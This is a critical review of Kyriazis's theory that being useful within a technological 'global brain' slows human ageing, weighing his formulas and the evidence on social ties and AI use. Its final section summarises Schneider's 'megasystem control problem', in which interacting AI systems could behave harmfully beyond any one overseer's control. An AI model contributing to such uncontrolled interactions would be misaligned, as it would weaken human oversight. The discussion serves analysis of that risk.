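Heylighen therefore recommends building up reserves through food and rest, and extending the repertoire through challenges that are varied, brief and as intense as is safe. Like Kyriazis, he rejects the idea of a single cure, since no one drug or technology could deal with every possible disturbance. But he still counts on medicine, hoping that a well-informed person can stay alive until the next breakthrough, use the years it adds to reach the one after, and so on. He estimated that life expectancy was rising by about one year every three years, so the rate would have to triple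 for it to rise by a year each year. His estimate was already generous, because the highest national life expectancy had been rising by about one year every four years.

The internet plays a different role in each theory. For Heylighen, it supplies knowledge, helps people buy what they need and speeds up research, so someone who reads everything and never posts could benefit fully. In Kyriazis's theory, that person contributes nothing to the network and would be expected to be among the first to die. Heylighen also warns that long, unbroken challenges drain the body's resources, while Kyriazis wants information-sharing to be "relentless".

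### Writing for transhumanists

Kyriazis developed his version of the global brain idea mostly on websites for people interested in the far future. His *About* page on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, lists 15 posts between November 2010 and July 2016. He also wrote for H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication, which published his articles on the global brain in March 2011 and on "real human avatars" in December 2012. His April 2013 Lifeboat Foundation post, *The Life Extension Hubris*, refers readers to both articles and to a third, dated 31 October 2012, on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank.

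These pieces are bolder than his papers. In one, published in H+ Magazine in November 2013 and then by the Lifeboat Foundation, he argued that reproduction matters less to evolution once technology secures survival. He took the visibility of homosexuality and other non-procreative preferences as an early sign of this change, and wondered whether falling sperm counts were another. But same-sex relationships were recorded long before digital technology, and changes in law and attitudes explain their visibility more simply. The theory is also too easy to confirm, since almost any fall in the birth rate would count in its favour, whatever the cause.

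His economic argument is more interesting. It takes two decades or more to raise and educate a person who can contribute to a technological society, and when that person dies the society loses the investment. In a post of October 2014 Kyriazis concluded that nature will come to need fewer resources to maintain an experienced human than to replace one. A society could well reach that conclusion and spend more on keeping its older experts healthy. But a saving to an employer or a state doesn't make the cells of a 70-year-old engineer repair themselves. The saving would have to lead to that repair somehow, most obviously through medicine, which Kyriazis thinks can't cure ageing.

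### The noeme

Kyriazis sets out the full theory in *Technological integration and hyper-connectivity* (2014), published in the journal *Complexity*. He compares three kinds of agent: nodes in a computer network, neurons in a brain and people in the global brain. All three take in information, process it, act on it and learn from the result. Kyriazis holds that common principles also determine how long each kind lasts.

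The third agent is strictly not a person but a noeme, his word for a person's combined intellectual and digital presence. The term comes from the Greek for a product of the mind. He thinks of noemes as replicators, like genes, because other people can imitate a successful one. His formula for a noeme at time t is:

N(t) = P·Wⁿ·S + L(t)·U

P is the person, W is the number of web pages connected to that person, and L(t) is the number of links at time t. S, the strength of the person's presence, is the sum of the consistency of the username (c), the expressive content of the pages (e) and online credibility (r). U, the unity of the connections, is the product of how frequent (f), how meaningful (m) and how repeatable (r(t)) they are. Kyriazis gives no units for these variables and no value for the exponent n.

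The table compares two imaginary people. Ann has 100 pages and connections of low meaningfulness, while Ben has 10 pages but connections ten times as meaningful. Otherwise they are alike, with P = 1, S = 3, 20 links, and a score of 1 for frequency and repeatability.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (W) | 100 | 10 |
| Meaningfulness (m) | 1 | 10 |
| N if n = 1 | 300 + 20 = 320 | 30 + 200 = 230 |
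| N if n = 2 | 30,000 + 20 = 30,020 | 300 + 200 = 500 |

Ann has the stronger noeme either way. To match her, Ben would need a meaningfulness of 14.5 if n is 1, and of 1,486 if n is 2. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory's initial dismissal of trivial information. The formula also adds the parts of S rather than multiplying them, so a spam account with no credibility and nothing to express still scores for every page as long as its username is consistent.

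### The Law of Requisite Usefulness

Kyriazis proposes what he calls a new cybernetic law, the Law of Requisite Usefulness. According to this law, a system retains an agent for a time proportional to the agent's contribution to the system's adaptability, or T = kC, where T is the time, C the contribution and k a constant. The formula for the noeme has no term for adaptability, so it can't be used to calculate C.

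Taken literally, "proportional" means that if someone of average usefulness lives to 80, someone twice as useful should live to 160 and someone half as useful should die at 40. Kyriazis says that real complex networks are scale-free, which means that a few members have very many links while most have few. If people's contributions are nearly as unequal, their lifespans should be too. But most people in rich countries die between 60 and 100, and the longest life on record, Jeanne Calment's 122 years, ended in 1997, when few people had used the web.

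Kyriazis also states the law more loosely, saying that the more useful an agent is, the more likely the system is to retain it. This version is harder to refute, but it no longer implies lives of any particular length, let alone indefinite ones.

His practical advice follows from the law. He tells people to be active on several social media sites, stay continually visible, earn respect there and share meaningful information that requires action. He also advises using one name everywhere, so that all of a person's contributions count towards the same noeme. *The Law of Requisite Usefulness*, a popular version on ScienceBlog, tells readers never to reject a friend request and to give as much information about themselves as possible. In it, he calls worries about privacy overrated and asks how often anyone abuses personal data for crime. Such abuse is quite common. According to the FBI, Americans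 aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024. Older people have the most to gain if Kyriazis is right, but his advice would make them easier targets.

Some of the network theory behind the advice is mistaken. Kyriazis correctly defines a strongly connected network as one with a path from any node to any other, but he infers that every human should ideally be directly connected to all the others. This doesn't follow, because a path can pass through other people. Direct links to eight billion people would also be impractical, since giving each person one second would take about 250 years. He expects the global brain to have a network diameter of 2, meaning that a typical pair of people would be two steps apart. The usual estimate of this distance in a random network is log N / log k, where N is the number of people and k is the number of links each one has,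 so a distance of 2 would require about 89,000 links per person.

### From neurons to people

Kyriazis argues for the law by analogy. If well-connected computer nodes and neurons last longer, well-connected people should too. He has good evidence that many neurons need activity to survive. For example, smells can save the nose's sensory neurons from programmed cell death, and new neurons in an adult brain are more likely to survive if researchers have made them more excitable.

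Biologists know a good deal about how activity and connections keep neurons alive. Active neurons switch on survival genes, and many neurons depend on growth factors from the cells they connect to, so a neuron without connections lacks them. For the analogy to hold, the global brain would have to send its useful members something comparable that slows ageing, and nobody has found such a thing. Society does give useful people money, status and better doctors, which can lengthen life, but these effects can be explained by ordinary causes without a new law.

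High connectivity isn't always good for neurons. Too much stimulation can kill them, as happens in a stroke. The dopamine neurons that die in Parkinson's disease are among the most heavily connected in the brain, and by some estimates a single one forms more than a million synapses. One theory is that they are vulnerable because maintaining so many connections takes a lot of energy. If people are like neurons, the most connected people might wear out first.

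Other cells in the body fit the law even worse. Red blood cells are indispensable, yet each lasts about four months, and many cells lining the gut last only a few days. The body preserves their function by replacing them. Brains keep most of their neurons for life partly because they can replace so few, whereas society trains new doctors and engineers every year. Network operators also replace their busiest computers as soon as better ones come along.

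Kyriazis's argument about "retention" has another gap. He cites research on Second Life, an online virtual world, where well-connected avatars lasted longer. But an avatar "dies" when its user decides to stop logging in, often because the user has few friends there, and that decision has nothing to do with bodily decay. His example of transplanted neurons has a similar weakness. Mouse neurons transplanted into rats can live for up to three years, about twice as long as the mice they came from, and Kyriazis suggests that noemes might likewise last as long as the global brain. But the neurons lived longer because their new host did, and a noeme is partly a digital record, which can outlast its owner without keeping the owner alive.

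Kyriazis concedes that the biological route from usefulness to a longer life is "yet unclear". He suggests that resources might move from the germ line to the body, and that outside stimulation might turn ageing cells back into young ones. To support the second idea, his preprint of February 2014 cites the STAP study by the Japanese biologist Haruko Obokata and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* that a brief acid bath could turn a mouse's white blood cells into stem cells. Other laboratories could not repeat the result, an inquiry found Obokata guilty of misconduct, and *Nature* retracted the study in July 2014, after the preprint had appeared. Even a sound result would have given his argument little support, because the acid acts directly on cells, while a social media post can affect an organ such as the liver only through the reader's nerves and hormones.

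### Social ties and mortality

Studies of people are better evidence than the analogies, at least for the claim that connected people live longer. Lisa Berkman and Leonard Syme followed almost 7,000 adults in Alameda County, California, for nine years and reported in 1979 that men with the fewest social ties were 2.3 times as likely to die during that time as men with the most. For women, the figure was 2.8. Differences in smoking, income and initial health did not explain the gap. In 2010 Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies with about 309,000 participants and found that people with stronger relationships had 50 per cent higher odds of survival.

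The study closest to Kyriazis's claim, published by William Hobbs and colleagues in 2016, matched 12 million Facebook profiles with California death records for people born between 1945 and 1989. In a given year, users were about 12 per cent less likely to die than non-users of similar age and sex, though the researchers warned that other differences between the groups might explain this. They therefore also compared users with one another. Those who posted many photos, a sign of meeting people face to face, had a lower risk of death. For online-only activity, such as sending messages, moderate users had the lowest risk.

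These details don't fit the advice to stay continually visible. Kyriazis also recommends trying to add connections, but sending many friend requests was not associated with a lower risk of death, while receiving many was.

Hobbs and colleagues stressed that they had found only an association, and the causation could run in reverse. Someone with an undiagnosed cancer may go out less, post fewer photos and make fewer friends before dying. In the records, isolation would appear to have come first and caused the death. Researchers can adjust for known illnesses but not for undiagnosed ones.

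The same problem affects research on usefulness itself. In 2007 Tara Gruenewald and colleagues reported on nearly 1,200 Americans in their seventies, whom they had followed for seven years. Those who rarely or never felt useful were more likely to become disabled or die. This is close to what Kyriazis predicts, but failing health also makes people feel less useful. Volunteering offers a better test, because researchers can assign people to it at random. A 2013 review by Caroline Jenkinson and colleagues found that volunteers had a 22 per cent lower risk of death in observational studies. Those studies also suggested that volunteering improved mood and well-being, but experimental trials did not confirm this effect.

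In his last post for the Lifeboat Foundation, in July 2016, Kyriazis relied on a study in which people who sought meaning in life showed less activity in genes linked to inflammation than people who sought pleasure. He added his own claim that the search for meaning is equivalent to "meaningful technological hyperconnection". The study itself was weak, because a 2014 reanalysis by Nicholas Brown and colleagues found that most arbitrary ways of dividing up its questionnaire also gave "significant" results.

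If social ties do protect people, and halve the risk of dying at every age, they would add about eight years of life, because an adult's risk doubles roughly every eight years. The 12 per cent reduction among Facebook users would add about a year and a half. Either gain would be worth having, but the risk would still rise with age, so neither would bring an indefinite lifespan.

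## Living and ageing among AI systems

Kyriazis worked out his theory of the global brain in the early 2010s, when going online mostly meant reading web pages and writing to other people. At that time he mentioned AI only in passing. By 2026 he included it in the environment that he thinks may slow ageing. This is a difficulty for his theory because people often use AI to avoid the kind of mental effort that the theory requires.

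### Statements on AI, 2012 to 2026

In *The Myth of the Longevity Elixir*, an article for the IEET, Kyriazis (2012) gave up on the hormones, antioxidants and other remedies he had once favoured. He told readers to look instead to society, then to the planet and the global brain, and finally to the universe, including the energy of black holes, but he did not mention AI.

In his 2014 paper on hyper-connectivity, Kyriazis predicts that people will eventually form "very intimate" one-to-one relationships with artificial intelligent networks. He took this idea from a 2001 workshop paper by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and linked it to Metcalfe's Law, according to which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. The law is based on the number of pairs that users can form, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. But these are pairs of people, so their number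 implies nothing about anyone's relationship with an AI.

Kyriazis's prediction of a network diameter of 2 makes more sense if a single AI system acts as a hub that everyone talks to. Each person then needs only one link, and any two people are two steps apart. The drawback for him is that people would be connected through the AI.

A year later Kyriazis (2015), in *Systems neuroscience in focus*, argued that people must extend their brains through technology. He based this on the Law of Requisite Variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a machine can fail in twelve ways, each needing a different repair. A mechanic who knows four repairs can fix at most four of the faults, and would need to know all twelve to fix any fault that occurs. Heylighen's inequality for the ageing body is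 a more detailed version of the same law.

Kyriazis infers that as the technological environment grows more complex, people have to keep increasing their brain function, mostly by using technology or merging with it. His main example is the brain-to-brain interface. In one experiment he cites, a person imagined firing a cannon in a video game, and a magnetic pulse to a second person's brain made that person's hand press the button. The article is an opinion piece. Its two reviewers, Mikhail Lebedev and Andrea Stocco, had both worked on such interfaces and were well placed to judge that part of it, but the interface experiments did not test whether anyone aged more slowly.

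Ashby's law doesn't require a better brain, either. The mechanic could look up the other eight repairs in a manual, or the manufacturer could redesign the machine so that it has only four faults. Both would satisfy the law without exercising the mechanic's memory. Kyriazis overlooks this because he treats a person and the artificial agents they use as one unit, the noeme, part of which is "outsourced". He even calls outsourcing mental abilities to the cloud an ideal way to augment the brain. Yet his theory of bodily repair depends on the brain doing the processing itself. If a search engine does it instead, the person's nerve cells have less to do, and the body has less need to repair them.

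He concedes in the same article that the benefits of his practical advice, such as staying visible online and using one username, "are not well studied". He calls some early findings promising, but the two papers he cites as support are about video games.

His next recorded involvement was with James, a €10,000 home robot for older people described in Cyprus Mail's *An easy-to-use robot allows elderly to age well in the digital world* (2022). James offers memory games and quizzes, and suggests more exercises in any area where the user's score drops. With the user's consent, it can also alert a doctor or relative. Kyriazis said James makes diagnosis easier, keeps people who live alone company and helps them get used to technology. The article describes the robot as "smart" but not as AI.

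More than 70 people in four countries had tried the system by then. The Cyprus Mail reports that users found it easy and enjoyable, but that its voice recognition had trouble with the Cypriot dialect. The newspaper gives no results on whether anyone's memory improved. Still, James fits Kyriazis's theory better than a search engine does, because it gives people more to do when they start to struggle.

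### The 2026 preprint

AI became part of Kyriazis's theory in July 2026, when Kyriazis, Gonos and Fontana described modern societies in *Cognitive Hormesis and Somatic Maintenance* as information-rich networks that increasingly include AI and demand "unremitting cognitive interaction". They propose that people who are meaningfully engaged in these "AI-mediated environments", both mentally and socially, may gain indirect biological benefits. The proposed mechanisms also appear in Kyriazis's earlier work: hormesis, environmental enrichment, and signals between body and germ line and between brain and body.

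The wording is much more cautious than that of the original Indispensable Soma Hypothesis. Mental engagement now "may contribute to neuronal maintenance" through known biological pathways, and "may indirectly influence" how the body allocates its resources. The goal is now to reduce the impact of ageing, and the abstract does not mention indefinite lifespans.

The Law of Requisite Usefulness has changed even more. In the 2014 version, useful agents lasted longer in proportion to their contribution. In the version Kyriazis and colleagues now give, useful agents "tend to become more integrated and functionally significant" within the system. This is easier to believe, but it is close to the tautology that agents who contribute more matter more, and it no longer predicts how long they live. The link to ageing now depends entirely on the biology. The abstract becomes less cautious about that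 biology as it goes on, and ends by stating as fact that mental engagement "modulates systemic repair pathways and enhances maintenance".

The three submitted the paper to the journal *JMIR Aging* on 29 July 2026. Public peer review opened the same day, with a closing date of 23 September. At that stage the journal had not accepted the paper.

### Whether AI adds mental effort or removes it

The best evidence for the preprint's general idea comes from older technology. In 2025 the neuropsychologist Jared Benge and the psychologist Michael Scullin published a meta-analysis of 57 studies with 411,430 adults, who were about 69 on average at the start. People who used digital technology had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 30 in 100 non-users were impaired, about 15 in 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26 per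 cent lower. The differences remained after adjustment for education, income and health.

These were observational studies, so the causation may partly run the other way. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up email because it has become too hard. Benge and Scullin called for more work on this. They also suggested that technology might help by being complicated to learn, by keeping people in touch, and by compensating for lapses with reminders and navigation, for instance. Only the first clearly fits Kyriazis's theory. For example, a phone that reminds someone to take their pills can help them live independently for longer because they no longer have to remember.

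An earlier experiment, reported by Denise Park and colleagues in 2014, supports the part about learning. Older adults spent about 16 hours a week for three months learning digital photography, quilting or both. Their memory for events improved more than that of people who spent the time socialising or doing undemanding activities. The quilters' results suggest that the benefit comes from learning something difficult, whether or not it involves technology.

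Unlike the technology in most of these studies, AI can do the difficult part of a task for the user. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested this in 2025 with 54 people, mostly students, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Recordings of electrical activity showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The weaker connections don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone's brain, since an easier task needs less activity, but Kyriazis's theory treats less activity as a problem even without such harm.

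Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how well students perform once AI is taken away, in a field experiment published in 2025 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. It improved practice results by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam performance, although its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

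In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported similar results for adults at work. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and averaged 50 per cent in a quiz on the library, against 67 per cent for the others. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations scored far better than those who had the assistant write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

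Experienced people may lose skills too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

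AI can also help people learn more. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students an AI tutor that led them through problems step by step. In the study, published in 2025, students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time.

The preprint's phrase "AI-mediated environments" is too broad, since it covers both the chatbot that lowered exam scores and the tutor that doubled learning. Kyriazis's own phrase "information that requires action" is a better criterion, because it includes a tutor that asks the next question and mostly excludes a chatbot that hands over a finished essay. Even with this criterion, the evidence doesn't show an effect on ageing. The AI experiments lasted from about an hour to a few months, none focused on older people, and none measured how fast anyone's body aged.

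### When AI is more useful than people

The Law of Requisite Usefulness applies to any agent in a complex adaptive system, including AI systems, which may come to contribute more than people do.

Suppose a translator contributes 10 units to the system's adaptability, and an AI then learns to do nine tenths of the same work. If contribution means what the system would lose without the translator, it drops to 1 unit, and under the original law the translator's expected lifespan falls by 90 per cent. If it means the work the translator actually does, it falls only once clients switch to the AI. Kyriazis doesn't specify which he means, but the word "indispensable" in his hypothesis about the soma suggests the first, because a person who can be replaced isn't indispensable.

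AI also weakens his economic argument that maintaining an experienced person costs less than replacing them. Training an AI model is expensive, but copying a trained one costs very little. If replacement is cheap, maintaining the person no longer saves money.

Kyriazis could reply that the person and the AI form a single noeme, so whatever the AI contributes also counts as the person's contribution. That might explain why the system would keep the noeme, but not why it would keep the body. If nearly all the useful work comes from the artificial part, the system could retain that part and let the rest age. He could also say that people will always contribute something AI cannot. In 2014 he gave a special role to "creative" agents, who help a network find new solutions, but his account doesn't reserve that role for humans.

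According to Kyriazis's 2014 paper, noemes that do not contribute to the global brain "are eventually eliminated", and the human host of a poorly integrated noeme can age and die early along with it. He adds that the global brain is not developing solely for the benefit of humans. In *The Global Brain Facilitates Human Biological Immortality*, the abstract for a seminar in Brussels, he ranked the global brain as the highest order of self-organised intelligent complexity that nature had yet achieved. Heylighen went further in an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the IEET site. He expected the global brain's solutions to become so good that any individual's intelligence "pales in comparison".

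In the 2014 paper and the 2015 article, Kyriazis does not say what would happen to people overtaken by AI. The 2026 version of the law avoids the worst outcome only because it no longer guarantees anyone's survival. For a translator who loses work to AI, the plausible health risks are the ordinary ones of losing income, company and purpose.

### Schneider and the control of linked AI systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, starts from a similar picture but reaches a much less comfortable conclusion. She argues that AI is becoming "hyperintelligent", a term covering both future superintelligence and present chatbots, which far outdo people at some tasks and fail oddly at others. She argues that these systems will connect with search engines, apps and sensors to form one or more global brains. People become part of one when they exchange feedback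 with it, for example through an ordinary phone. She thinks that hyperintelligent AI and the feedback loops already exist, and that a global brain will exist within five to ten years if it doesn't already.

Her timing is hard to test because she also thinks governments may be running global brains in secret, so failing to find one would prove little. Whatever the timing, her worry about control depends only on competing organisations building many AI systems that affect one another.

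Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem. Each company tests and corrects its own product, but harmful behaviour can arise from how the products interact, and no company or government has authority over all of them. She compares the present approach to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. Checking twenty AI services separately takes twenty tests, but those services form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. One app can also feed several networks, so users may join a network whose boundaries nobody knows.

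Kyriazis and Schneider both compare people to cells that join to form an animal. Kyriazis infers that a well-integrated part is looked after. Schneider points out that cells in a body lose freedoms they would have alone, and that a global brain could restrict people in the same way. The biology supports her at least as well as him, because bodies routinely kill their own cells when this benefits the whole.

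Kyriazis and Schneider also judge the same technology differently. In 2015 Kyriazis recommended smart cities and networks of connected objects because they put more information into people's surroundings. Schneider accepts that a worldwide network of sensors could warn of natural disasters and disease, but notes that a state could use it to watch everyone. Kyriazis wants people to connect more, but Schneider worries that they will rely on chatbots for thinking and company, use their own abilities less and become easier to manipulate.

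Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe a feedback loop in which people's choices produce the data that train AI models, and the models then shape what people choose next. They warn that this often has unintended effects on the whole system. A person in this loop could become highly "useful" by supplying clicks that make a recommendation system more addictive. Under Kyriazis's law, that contribution would be rewarded if it helped the system adapt, whether or not it did people any good.

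Ashby's law is also relevant to Schneider's problem. A regulator who can only approve or withdraw individual products has too few responses for everything that might arise when those products interact. Kyriazis uses the law to argue for closer integration with technology but does not apply it to the control of AI. Neither his 2014 paper nor his 2015 article discusses loss of control or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and the abstract of the 2026 preprint mentions neither.
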